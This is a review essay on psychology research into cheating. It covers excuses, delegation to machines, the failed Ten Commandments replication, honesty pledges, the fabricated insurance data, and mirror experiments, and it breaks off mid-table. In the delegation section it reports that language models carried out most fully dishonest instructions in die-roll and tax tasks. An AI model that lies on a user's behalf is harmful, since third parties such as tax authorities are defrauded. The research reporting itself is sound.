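Vague rules should make excuses even easier to find than spare rolls do. Shalvi and his co-authors imagine a man on a business trip to his home town who takes his father to an expensive restaurant. He wonders whether to claim the meal as a travel expense, and tells himself that the rules aren't clear and that his father always gives good business advice. In a similar example from Bassarak and colleagues, someone who lives 19.5 kilometres from work rounds the distance up to 20 and qualifies for a larger tax refund.

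These examples are plausible, but the die experiments don't test them. Participants were clearly told to report the first roll, and only the description of breaking that rule was open to interpretation. A proper test would give some people a precise rule and others a vague one, with the same money at stake and the same chance of getting caught. It would also need to separate excuses from honest confusion, since some people break a vague rule because they misunderstand it. Shalvi and his co-authors recommend that organisations spell out their rules and give concrete examples of misconduct, but they offer this as an implication of their theory and don't cite an experiment in which it reduced cheating.

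People can also excuse a lie because it helps someone else, even when the rule is clear. The same review describes an experiment by Conrads and colleagues in which people were more willing to lie about a die roll when a partner shared the proceeds.

### Telling a machine what you want

People can also be vague in the instructions they give to others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people in the United States report ten die rolls for one to six cents each, depending on the number. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report for them.

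| Method | What people had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Report each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Say which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Choose one of three sets of sample reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to use the machine, and about half did. Their honesty rates were very similar.

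To cheat using rules, a person has to write out the lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she only has to say that she wants to make money, which honest people want too. The machine works out how, and she can tell herself that she never asked it to lie, even if she knows what it will do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct.

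The 15 percent figure exaggerates the effect, however. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest. If everyone had set it at random, 14 percent would have counted as honest. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit may not have meant to request a lie. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the categories alone don't explain the effect. The drop from 75 to 50 percent is still easier to interpret, because people who chose a dishonest set of examples could see the false reports in it.

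Another experiment in the same paper complicates the explanation. People wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. By their own account, only 25 percent asked for any cheating, about the same as with explicit rules, though outside readers put the figure at 40 percent. So the chance to be vague isn't enough by itself to increase cheating. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a ready-made euphemism than to compose one.

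Another explanation is that delegation spreads the blame, and there is evidence for this from experiments without machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose an agent to make a donation decision for them. They tended to choose the agents who would give the least, so donations fell.

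Shifting blame to the machine could well explain the drop in honesty from 95 to 75 percent under explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Someone who writes out the lie can't hide behind vague wording, but she can still blame the machine for carrying it out. Blame doesn't so easily explain the further drop to 50 percent, since people in both groups had a machine to blame. People might blame the machine more when vaguer instructions leave more of the decision to it. But shifting blame only in one's own eyes is itself a way to protect one's self-image, so the blame and self-image explanations differ only when people care what others would think.

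The experiments with written instructions give some reason to doubt that blame is the main factor. In the die-roll task, people asked human agents for about as much cheating as they asked machines for, although a person can share responsibility in a way that a program arguably can't. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked machines for slightly more. The human agents had an obvious excuse, since someone had told them to cheat and they earned more by obeying. Yet Köbis and colleagues report that they carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

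Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions. The answers might have shown whether people who used the dial felt less guilty than people who wrote out a lie, but the researchers found no clear way to interpret them.

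## Moral reminders and the failed Ten Commandments replication

A moral reminder is supposed to make people compare what they are doing with their own standards. It isn't meant to change the act or, as an excuse does, give them a kinder description of it.

Suppose a student has solved three grids and is about to claim five. If she isn't thinking about honesty, she may treat the extra two as rounding up and think no worse of herself. But if she has just been reminded of lying and theft, she sees the claim as an example of both, and has to choose between the money and her good opinion of herself. The reminder adds no penalty and no risk of getting caught, so on Becker's account it should not affect whether she cheats.

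### The original experiment

In Experiment 1, Mazar and colleagues gave 229 students a booklet of tasks. Just before the matrix task, half of the students listed ten books they had read in high school, and half listed as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. Some students in each half then reported their own scores, while the experimenters checked the other students' scores. The table compares the groups' average scores with those in the replication.

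| Grids solved | Original | Replication (19 labs) |
|---|---|---|
| Could cheat, listed books | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Could cheat, listed Commandments | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| Could not cheat, listed books | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Could not cheat, listed Commandments | 3.12 | 3.20 |

In the original study, students who listed books and could cheat reported 1.16 more grids than their control group. Students who listed the Commandments reported 0.35 fewer than theirs, so the reminder seemed to eliminate cheating. Ariely often told audiences that nobody in the Commandments group cheated. His co-author On Amir corrects this in an interview in *Dan Ariely Investigation by The Source*, the Behavioral Scientist's translated transcript of an Israeli television programme. The students had kept their sheets, so the researchers could only say that cheating fell on average.

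The result was also less solid than it looked. The reminder apparently lowered reports by 1.45 grids, but there were only about 1.16 false grids to remove. Chance must account for part of the difference, unless the Commandments made honest students claim fewer grids than they had solved. The true reduction could plausibly have been between 0.29 and 2.61 grids. Little money was at stake, too. Only two of the 229 students won payment, at $10 a grid, so each false claim was worth about nine cents on average.

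Even a solid result would not have shown that self-image was responsible. The Commandments might make a religious student feel that God is watching, or suggest to any student that the experimenters care about honesty. (Researchers have used mirrors and pictures of eyes to try to separate self-awareness from the feeling of being watched.)

### What 25 laboratories found

Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in 13 countries. In the main analysis of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, those who could cheat reported 0.11 more grids after listing the Commandments than after listing books. The simple averages in the table differ by 0.20 because the main estimate gives more weight to the more precise laboratories. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 fewer grids to 0.31 more, so even the largest reduction in that range is a small fraction of the original effect.

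If the reminder worked in some places and not in others, the laboratories' results should have differed by more than chance would produce. Verschuere and colleagues checked this with a statistic that averages about 18 when 19 laboratories differ only by chance, and they got 13.2. Each laboratory had only about 120 people in the relevant comparison, so the test could have missed modest differences, but nothing suggests that a strong effect in some laboratories cancelled out a reversed effect in others. Reports were lower after the Commandments in seven of the 19 laboratories, and none of those seven differences was larger than chance could explain.

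Religious belief made no detectable difference. Participants rated their own religiousness and their belief in God, and in a punishing God, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each extra point in a laboratory's average rating, the number of grids the Commandments group reported rose by 0.17 relative to the books group. A religious reminder should have the opposite effect, but this result could be due to chance. The comparison is between laboratories, so it is weak evidence about whether devout individuals react differently from their classmates. But two of the laboratories were at religious universities, where the Commandments should have meant a lot to many students. The Commandments group reported 0.09 fewer grids than the books group at Abilene Christian University and 0.19 more at Brigham Young University–Idaho. Both intervals exclude a reduction as large as the original 1.45.

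### Was there any cheating to reduce?

A moral reminder cannot reduce cheating if nobody is cheating, and it is unclear how much the participants cheated. The estimate depends on which scores are used as the baseline for honest performance.

| Extra grids reported by people who could cheat | After listing books | After listing Commandments |
|---|---|---|
| Original: compared with checked scores | 1.16 | −0.35 |
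| Replication: compared with the control group's own claims (19 labs) | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.44) |
| Replication: compared with checked scores (25 labs) | 0.56 (0.35 to 0.77) | 0.83 (0.59 to 1.06) |

By the main measure, in the middle row, people who listed books hardly cheated. The bottom row uses the original method and suggests more cheating, but honest mistakes in the control group inflate that estimate. In the 19 main laboratories, control participants who had listed books claimed to have solved 3.24 grids on average, but the experimenters could verify only about 2.6 on their sheets. Presumably few of these participants were lying, since they had to hand in their sheets. Mistakes of this size could produce the whole gap of 0.56 without any cheating.

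The main measure may also miss some cheating, because people in the control groups could work past the time limit too. If the reminder discouraged this, control participants who listed the Commandments should have claimed fewer grids than those who listed books, but the two groups differed by only 0.01 grids on average.

So little cheating makes a partial effect very hard to detect. If people who list books falsely claim 0.15 grids each and the Commandments cut cheating in half, the reminder would lower the average by only 0.075. Scores varied widely (the standard deviation was about 2.7), so an 80% chance of detecting such a small change would require more than 20,000 people in each group. If the true figure is 0.56, about 1,500 people in each group would be enough, and the 25 laboratories together had nearly that many. The replication was therefore a fair test of whether the Commandments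 halve cheating only if most of that larger gap was really cheating.

Apparent cheating was greatest in six of the 25 laboratories, where people who listed books and could cheat reported at least one grid more than the control group's checked average, similar to the gap of 1.16 in the original study. Across these six, the Commandments group reported an average of 0.15 grids *more* than the books group. Choosing laboratories this way should favour the reminder, because a books group that scores high by luck makes the Commandments group look restrained. Six laboratories are not many, and some of their gaps may be counting errors, but if the reminder eliminated cheating, the Commandments group should have reported fewer grids than the books group.

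The replication is strong evidence against the claim that recalling the Ten Commandments eliminates or greatly reduces cheating in this task. On either measure, people who had listed them still over-reported by more than chance would easily explain. The replication is weaker evidence against the broader idea that people cheat less when they have their standards in mind. Neither experiment measured what participants were thinking about, and listing the Commandments may be little more than a memory exercise. Several of them concern worship or family, and a student trying to remember them isn't necessarily thinking about her own honesty.

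The replication also doesn't weaken the evidence that people take less than they could, because that evidence never depended on reminders. But Mazar and colleagues said that attention to standards is one of two things that move the threshold, and the Ten Commandments experiment was the best-known evidence for this. Anyone who defends that part of the theory by calling the reminder too weak needs to say beforehand which reminders are strong enough, because otherwise every failure can be blamed on the reminder.

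### The original researchers' reply

Amir, Mazar and Ariely (2018) responded to the replication in *Replicating the Effect of the Accessibility of Moral Standards on Dishonesty*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, the reasons they gave for the different results included that the replication tested people in smaller groups and that its participants may have known more about research on dishonesty.

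The first difference is real. The original students took part in a single session, whereas the replication required at least 50 people in a room and asked laboratories to aim for 100 or more. People may feel less anonymous in a smaller group and cheat less, which would leave less cheating for the reminder to reduce. That could explain the low level of cheating on the main measure. But it doesn't explain why the reminder failed in the six laboratories with the largest gaps, and it fits poorly with the researchers' own view that the risk of detection has little to do with how much people cheat. In their Experiment 6, people took only a little extra even after they had shredded the evidence.

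The second explanation is harder to test, because Verschuere and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had heard of such studies. Students who suspect that a task is about cheating might cheat less. But familiarity with this research presumably varied a good deal across the 13 countries, and the results varied no more than chance would predict. A student who recognised the Ten Commandments experiment would also know its expected result, and if she played along, she would make that result more likely to reappear.

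Verschuere and colleagues mention other differences between the original experiment and the replication. The original took place at an elite university more than a decade earlier, when the rewards and the risk of getting caught may have seemed different. Nobody kept a record of the other tasks in the original booklet. In the replication, participants first did tasks from another study that shared the booklet. They unscrambled sentences, some of them about hostile behaviour, and judged a man who had told a beggar to find a job. These tasks were balanced across the groups, so they could hardly have created a false difference between the Commandments and books groups, though they might have changed how much everyone cheated. The replication also projected a stopwatch at the front of the room, which may have made people less willing to keep working past the time limit.

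Chance is a simpler explanation. If the reminder had no effect, an experiment the size of the original would still produce a difference of at least 1.45 grids, in either direction, about once in 70 attempts. Such results are rare, but journals tend to publish the experiments that find a difference, and Bartoš found signs of this bias in research on dishonesty.

How the original experiment took place is also disputed. According to The Behavioral Scientist's transcript, Amir said that it started in 2002 and that Aimee Drolet, a professor at UCLA, had offered to run it for Ariely and sent back the data. Drolet did not remember it, but thought she had probably given some of his questionnaires to students. She was sure that the experiment described in the paper, with its raffle, cash reward and supervisor, never happened at UCLA, and the university told the programme the same. Ariely replied that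 he and his two co-authors remember the details as they published them, and that he no longer has data from research that old. The dispute makes explanations based on group size hard to evaluate, since they depend on the original session having happened as described, but it does not establish that anyone made up the results.

### Other moral reminders

The replication tested one religious reminder in one task. Two years later, *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* (Nichols, Lang and colleagues, 2020) still described replications of religious reminders as scarce. But researchers have tested many secular reminders, including reminders of honour codes, with mixed results.

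One reason for the mixed results may be that reminders work on some people and not others. Segel, Pittarello and colleagues (2020), in *If It's Broken, Fix It*, measured honesty in a field study and reciprocity in online studies. They varied the wording of the reminder and the number of people whom bad behaviour would hurt, but people's behaviour before they saw the reminder mattered most. A reminder can't reduce cheating in someone who would have been honest anyway, so its average effect depends partly on who is in the sample.

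Reminders look better when researchers pool studies of many kinds of behaviour. *Forced to face the truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders and found an average effect of 0.24 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*. The reminders were about the consequences of an act, what other people do or approve of, or morality in general, and all three kinds worked on average. Information about consequences worked best, but it can tell people something they didn't know, so its success isn't evidence that drawing attention to what they already know is enough. Messages about what people ought to do were more likely to backfire.

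In 12 percent of the studies, behaviour was statistically significantly worse with a reminder. If no reminder did harm, chance should produce such a result in at most about 2.5 percent of studies at the usual significance threshold. Some reminders therefore probably do make behaviour worse, and the average of 0.24 combines effects that differ a good deal.

The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026) describes a second meta-analysis, by Sylvia Xu and four colleagues, which also found a small positive effect. Appeals worked better when they mentioned what most other people do or stressed why failing to comply is wrong, and worse when they used pushy language. They found no condition in which appeals did harm on average. This is compatible with the 12 percent, because a type of message can help on average and still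 backfire in particular studies.

Neither result transfers easily to secret cheating. The two meta-analyses cover socially desirable behaviour in general. People often learn what to do from an appeal to recycle or get vaccinated, whereas participants in a cheating experiment already know the rule and can gain money by breaking it. Publication bias may also have inflated the pooled averages. In the Ten Commandments replication, an effect of 0.24 would have reduced cheating by about two-thirds of a grid, and the results rule out a reduction that large. But people seem to have cheated by less than that after listing books, so even a reminder of average strength could not have had its full effect.

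Verschuere and colleagues recommend that future studies use tasks in which cheating is unambiguous, such as the sender-receiver game, or a coin toss in which the experimenters record each person's prediction before that person reports whether it was right. They also suggest trying secular reminders such as an honour pledge, although people who sign a pledge are making a promise as well as being reminded. Even the private die roll would be much better than the matrix task. The Zurich students claimed on average about one franc more than honest reporting would have earned them, with a standard deviation of roughly a franc and a half. A study with fewer than 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a reminder that halved this excess.

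## Honesty pledges, signatures and fabricated data

An honesty pledge is both a reminder and a promise. Suppose a student promises, before the matrix task, to claim only the grids in which she found the pair. If she then claims a grid she nearly solved, she can't easily call it rounding up, because she has also broken her word. In terms of self-concept maintenance, that difficulty lowers her threshold, the amount she can cheat and still see herself as honest.

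Pledges could also work in ways that have little to do with self-image. Peer, Mazar and colleagues point out in *Honesty pledges* that a pledge may remind people that somebody could check their report and punish them. It may also tell them what counts as honest. A student who had assumed that near misses counted would claim less after reading the rule, whatever she thinks of herself. An implied threat should stop working once people are sure that nobody can check, and a clearer rule should help only where the original rule was vague.

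### An honour code that did not exist

In Experiment 2, which also varied the pay, Mazar and colleagues had some students sign a statement that the matrix task fell under their university's honour code. Students who could cheat reported solving 5.5 grids on average without the statement and 3.0 with it. Students who could not cheat solved 3.3. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 70 students, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 2.5 grids.

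The experiment took place at two universities without honour codes, so the effect can't have come from years of living under one. Breaking the code in the experiment carried no real penalty, but the students may not have known that. Someone who reads that a test falls under an honour code might reasonably assume that the university punishes violations, so an implied threat explains the result about as well as self-image does.

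The replication of the Ten Commandments experiment did not include the honour code, and nobody appears to have repeated that part directly. In 2024 the journal that published the original paper attached an expression of concern about the replicability of its results, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

### Moving the signature to the top

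Most forms have people sign at the end, after filling in the numbers. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman proposed in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people would be more honest if they signed first.

This was a clever test of the theory. Both groups sign the same statement, so they make the same promise, read the same rule and face the same threat. They differ only in whether they think about honesty before or after they report. If signing first reduces cheating, the natural explanation is that people are thinking about their standards when they are tempted to cheat.

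The paper reported three studies. In Study 1, 101 people did the matrix task for $1 a grid, threw away their worksheets and filled in a "tax" form with their earnings and travel expenses. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers work out who had lied. Seventy-nine percent of the people who signed at the bottom of the form overstated their score, compared with 37 percent of those who signed at the top. People who signed at the top exaggerated by an average of 0.77 grids and claimed an average of $5.27 for travel, compared with 3.94 grids and $9.62 for those who signed at the bottom. Study 2 repeated the comparison with 60 people and found a smaller effect.

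Study 3 was a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurance company reported their odometer readings. Insurers tend to charge more for cars that people drive further, so drivers have a reason to understate their mileage. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of 10 percent. Governments began to redesign forms to put the signature at the top.

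### Six failed replications

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Bazerman wanted to extend the finding to online forms, but they repeatedly failed to reproduce it. After five studies, they invited the rest of the original team to help repeat Study 1. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported all six attempts, with 5,794 participants in total.

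In the direct replication, 1,235 people did the matrix task and filled in the tax form. The original study had found a reduction in claimed performance with a Cohen's *d* of 1.05. The replication's 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.15. Travel claims did not fall either.

These results are more damaging than the failure to replicate the Ten Commandments result, because this time there was plenty of cheating to reduce. In the direct replication, 56 percent of the comparison group cheated. The other five studies varied the task, the stakes, the participants and whether people signed on paper or on a screen, but none of these changes altered the result. Kristal and colleagues also cite a trial by a UK local authority in which moving the signature on a tax form made no significant difference.

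They limited their conclusion to where people sign. Their studies were not designed to test whether signing an honesty statement is better than signing nothing.

While preparing the paper, the team noticed that the two groups in the insurance data had differed before the experiment began. The cars of customers who would later sign at the top had about 15,000 fewer miles on the odometer than the other group's cars. That gap is six times the effect the study had reported, and random assignment should have produced almost no gap. The team suspected that the randomisation had gone wrong and posted the data online. According to The Duke Chronicle (2021), Bazerman later said that he and Shu had favoured retracting the 2012 paper at this point but that the other three authors had not.

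### The invented odometer readings

Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. Data Colada published the evidence in August 2021.

Normally, most people drive a moderate distance, and few drive very little or a great deal. In the insurance file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and there were none above 50,000. For the first car on each policy, the file listed 1,339 customers who had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none who had driven further. A random number generator with a cap of 50,000 would produce this pattern.

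The rounding was also wrong. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it to the nearest hundred or thousand, and the older readings in the file contained many round numbers. The readings from the experiment contained no more round numbers than expected by chance.

Even some of the older readings were fake. Among the readings for customers' first cars, exactly half were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Customers with Calibri readings tended to have a close match in Cambria, whose odometer reading was higher by less than 1,000 miles. For all 22 Calibri customers with four cars, a single Cambria customer matched them in this way on every car. None of a million simulations produced two halves this similar by chance. Apparently somebody had copied the real customers' data and added a small random number to each mileage to disguise the copies.

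The file alone doesn't show who did this. Ariely told Data Colada that he was the only author in contact with the insurer, which leaves Ariely, somebody in his laboratory or somebody at the company as the people who could have done it. The file's properties list Ariely as its creator. In an earlier version that he sent to Mazar in February 2011, the effect ran in the wrong direction. He told her he had accidentally switched the two groups' labels while renaming them, and she switched them back.

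In July 2021, Shu, Gino and a third author asked the journal to retract the paper, in a statement that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes. The journal did so on 13 September.

### A second set of altered data

Two years later, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) argued in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that Study 1 of the same paper also contained altered data, and that a different person was responsible. They wrote that Gino had been the only author involved in collecting and analysing those data.

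The spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, but eight rows were duplicated or out of place. Those rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and moving a row doesn't change that order. Judging by this record, several of the misplaced rows had probably started in other groups. Participant 12's row, for instance, was in the group that signed at the top, but it had originally been between participants 8 and 13 in the group that signed at the bottom.

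Uri and colleagues also suspected that Study 2 was fake, but did not present evidence for that.

### What the institutions decided

Harvard investigated four studies by Gino, including this one, and its committee concluded that she had committed research misconduct in all four, according to *Results of Harvard internal investigation*, a repost of a *Science* news story. Gino denies it, and her lawyer said that Harvard had found no evidence that she modified data. The university placed her on leave, took away her named professorship and told her to request retractions. She sued in August 2023. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025), a report for the public broadcaster GBH.

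In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims. He found that Harvard's decision had a substantial basis in the evidence, but stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*).

Gino has asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that she argues he applied the wrong standard, that three of the four papers were too old for Harvard's rules to cover, and that the finding on the fourth relied on a timeline of computer files that even Harvard's expert disputed. At the end of November, the court had not entered a final judgment or ruled on a counterclaim in which Harvard accuses her of defamation and of giving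 the university a falsified dataset to clear her name.

Duke University's inquiry into Ariely ended differently. In *About the investigation of my work*, a statement that Duke approved, Ariely (2024) wrote that the committee had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data, but had decided that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the 2012 paper. This is Ariely's own account of the committee's findings. Nobody has publicly established who invented the odometer readings.

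In 2026, new evidence appeared about another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination, not cheating. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined data files sent from Ariely's email account to another researcher in 2006. In one group of 20 people, 18 had made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of three proofreading tasks. The three bloggers concluded that somebody had tampered with the data or made them up. The journal retracted the paper in September. Retraction Watch reports that Ariely accepts that the data "cannot be trusted" and says he isn't sure what happened.

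### Which findings survive

The damage to research on self-image and cheating is serious but limited. The table sets out how the misconduct cases affect the main results.

| Finding | Who produced the data | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Signing at the top, insurance study | Ariely supplied the file; its true origin is unknown | Fabricated; paper retracted |
| Signing at the top, laboratory Study 1 | Gino | Harvard found misconduct, which Gino denies; paper retracted; effect did not replicate |
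| Effects of the Ten Commandments, honour code, tokens and pay; cheaters' self-ratings | Mazar, Amir and Ariely | Expression of concern, but no finding of fabrication; only the Commandments effect has had a large replication, and it failed |
| Partial lying in the Zurich die rolls | Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi | Unaffected |
| People take far less than they could | Many teams, pooled by Abeler and colleagues | Unaffected |

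The basic puzzle remains, because a few unreliable studies could hardly change an average pooled from so many. A different group of researchers ran the experiments on noun wording ("don't be a cheater"). Gino co-authored the 2015 review of self-serving justifications that Shalvi led, but the die-roll experiments it relies on most were not hers.

Nobody has shown that the data in the 2008 paper by Mazar and colleagues are false, and it would be unfair to treat a shared author as proof that they are. But the paper supplies most of the direct evidence for self-concept maintenance, and much of that evidence comes from single experiments that no other team has repeated. Until another team repeats the honour code experiment, its result deserves much less weight than the size of the effect suggests.

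### Do pledges work?

Newer and much larger studies suggest that some pledges do reduce cheating. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran the largest, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2024 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States for an online game in which players could earn more by evading tax. Some took no oath, and the rest took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected.

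Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If none of them worked, chance would produce about one significant result in 21 tests, and that result would be as likely to show harm as benefit. The best oath nearly halved evasion, so people who took no oath must have evaded somewhat more than 17 percent of the time or of the tax due. Luck probably contributed to its being the best of 21, so a repeat test of that oath would probably show a smaller gain.

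Ariely co-wrote the study with many others, but the result doesn't depend on data that he alone handled. He and Mazar also worked with Peer and other colleagues on a set of pledge experiments, and the team registered its plans in advance and posted its data. The four online studies included more than 5,000 people. The first used a version of the matrix task with 20 seconds for each grid and a bonus of 10 pence for every grid people said they had solved. Before starting, some participants promised to report a solution only after carefully checking that two numbers added up to 10.

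People who copied out the pledge cheated less, but only reading it had no effect. In a second study, adding a first name or initials to the pledge worked about as well as copying it. The effect of copying also lasted into a second task after a short delay. The simplest explanation is that people skim a pledge unless they have to do something with it, and a third study found that copying made them pay more attention to the text. But this pledge both states the rule and makes a promise, so people who read it carefully might have cheated less because of either one.

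Peer and colleagues also review trials outside the laboratory, with mixed results:

- The US government added a promise of accuracy to the top of a form on which vendors report their sales. The median amount they reported rose by $445, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in a quarter.
- The UK tax authority credited a declaration at the start of business tax returns with £200 million in extra revenue over a year. The declaration also warned of fines and prosecution, so this may be deterrence.
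- In Guatemala, a pledge inside a pop-up window that taxpayers had to clear before filing had no effect.
- Students who signed a pledge before an exam appeared to cheat *more* than those who did not, perhaps because the pledge suggested that cheating was common.

The tax trials can't isolate the effect of self-image, because a false tax return is risky with or without a pledge. Online games isolate it better, and the best pledges in those games have moderate effects at most.

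### Promising to act honestly or to be honest

Zickfeld and colleagues found that the content of an oath mattered, but neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would do best. Their experiment doesn't establish that an oath about being an honest person works better than a promise to report a number correctly, as might be expected if self-image is what makes pledges work. Many of the experts presumably knew the research on identity, so if identity wording had a large and simple advantage, the best oaths would probably have been easier to guess.

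Even with 21,506 participants, the experiment is a weak test of this question because it contains only 21 wordings. If the oaths that mention identity are also longer, more formal or less clear about the rule, we can't tell which feature made the difference. In *How pledges reduce dishonesty* (2024), the published version of the experiments by Peer, Mazar and colleagues, the pledge that worked was a promise to check that two numbers added up to 10. It did not mention what kind of person the participant was, so a pledge can evidently reduce cheating without appealing to identity. Testing whether such an appeal would help requires two pledges that differ in nothing else.

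## Mirrors and watching eyes: self-awareness compared with observation

A mirror isolates the effect of self-image better than a pledge does, because it contains no rule, promise or threat. If people cheat less in front of one, it is probably because they are thinking about themselves. The mirror should make them compare what they are doing with their own standards. Researchers have also tried pictures of eyes, which should instead make people feel that somebody else is judging them.

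The difference matters most when a person is certain that nobody can find out. Suppose a student has privately rolled a 2 and is about to report a 5. If she cares what she thinks of herself, a mirror should still discourage her from lying, because she knows what she rolled. If she cares only about her reputation and thinks it through, a picture of eyes should have no effect, because it doesn't let anyone see her roll. But Nettle and colleagues (2013) suggest that people detect a gaze automatically, so that even crude images of eyes can influence someone who has been told she is anonymous.

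The two cues also overlap. A mirror shows a pair of eyes, and people in a psychology laboratory may wonder whether someone is watching from behind it. Conversely, feeling watched can make people think about themselves.

### Mirrors, voices and Halloween sweets

The mirror experiments come from the theory of objective self-awareness, which Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund published in 1972. They proposed that a person's attention is either on the world or on herself. When it is on herself, she compares herself with her standards and feels bad if she falls short. She can then behave better, or she can escape the feeling by thinking about something else. In terms of self-concept maintenance, a mirror increases attention to standards.

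In 1976, Edward Diener and Mark Wallbom gave undergraduates a timed anagram test and counted how many kept working after time ran out. Some students faced a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice, while others had no mirror and heard a stranger's voice. Ross and colleagues (2011) report that 71 percent cheated without the mirror and 7 percent with it.

Hardly any other experiment on cheating has found a gap this large. But *The Effect of Self-Awareness and Competition on Dishonesty* (Çıbık and Sgroi, 2021) describes the study as quite modest in size and notes that no money was at stake. The percentages would fit two groups of 14, with ten cheats in one and one in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a gap even in groups that small, but small studies with striking results tend to overestimate the effect.

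Arthur Beaman, Bonnel Klentz, Edward Diener and Soren Svanum tested the effect of mirrors outside the laboratory in *Self-awareness and Transgression in Children* (1979). An adult told trick-or-treaters to take one sweet each and left them alone with the bowl, which in some cases had a mirror behind it. The mirror reduced stealing among children who had just given their name and address, but not among those who had stayed anonymous. This difference is hard to explain by self-image alone, because an anonymous child also knows how many sweets he took. Saying his name may make a child think of himself as an individual, which would strengthen the mirror's effect. He might also worry about being caught, because the adult knows his name and address.

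Duval and Wicklund's theory doesn't specify which standard people compare themselves with. A student who believes that a test measures intelligence may be more ashamed of failing than of cheating. *Objective self-awareness, standards of evaluation, and moral behavior* (Vallacher and Solodky, 1979) describes an experiment that varied the standard. People worked on puzzles, most of them impossible, and believed that success depended either on ability or on luck. Half of them faced a mirror and heard their own voice. Falk (2017), in *Facing Yourself*, cites the experiment as evidence that self-awareness inhibits cheating, but adds that in other research self-awareness made people fairer and more honest when moral standards were salient. A mirror may therefore have little effect without a moral reminder or an obviously moral choice.

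### Seeing one's own face

Falk replaced the mirror with a webcam. In curtained cubicles, 287 students in Bonn chose whether to earn 8 euros by giving another participant a painful but harmless electric shock. Some saw live video of their own face, which nobody else could see and nobody recorded. Others saw either no video or a silent clip of a well-known television newsreader, included to check whether any face, or any distraction, would have the same effect.

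Of the students who saw their own face, 54 percent chose the shock, compared with 68 percent of those who saw the newsreader and 72 percent of those who saw no video. The gap between the first two groups could plausibly be from 1 to 28 percentage points.

Falk predicted this from a model of self-signalling, in which people learn what they are like from what they do. The model has moral people, who value the good they do, and immoral people, who always take the money. A moral person turns the money down if

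*v* × *e* − *c*/*β* + *μ* × (*v* − *v̄*) > 0

Here *e* is the benefit to the other person, *v* is how much a moral person values it, and *c* is the cost of doing the right thing. For people with imperfect self-control, *β* is below 1, which makes the cost count for more. The average of *v* across both kinds of people, *v̄*, is what someone would assume about himself if he learned nothing from his choice. Only moral people refuse the money, so refusing it raises his assessment of himself from *v̄* to *v*. The weight *μ* is how much attention he pays to his self-image, and seeing his own face should increase it. A moral person who would otherwise have narrowly decided to take the money will then refuse it.

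The experiment is decent evidence that seeing oneself can change a moral choice, but not evidence about lying. The instructions bluntly described the choice as inflicting pain on someone for money, which left little room for excuses, and the computer recorded everyone's choice. Falk speculated that people would also lie less when they saw their own faces.

### Writing about past lies

Çıbık and Sgroi had people think about themselves by writing. Most of the 1,260 participants in their online experiment described a time in the past year when they had been honest, told a harmless lie or told a lie that hurt somebody. A control group wrote nothing. Honest and dishonest memories had similar effects, so the researchers combined the three writing groups.

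In the first wave, people did a matrix task and also played a sender-receiver game, in which they could earn more by sending another player a false message. The second wave had only a matrix task, with a bonus for people whose reported score was in the top half. Both tasks came in a low-pay and a high-pay version, and the results were similar. These are the low-pay results:

| | Wrote nothing | Wrote about honesty or dishonesty |
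|---|---|---|
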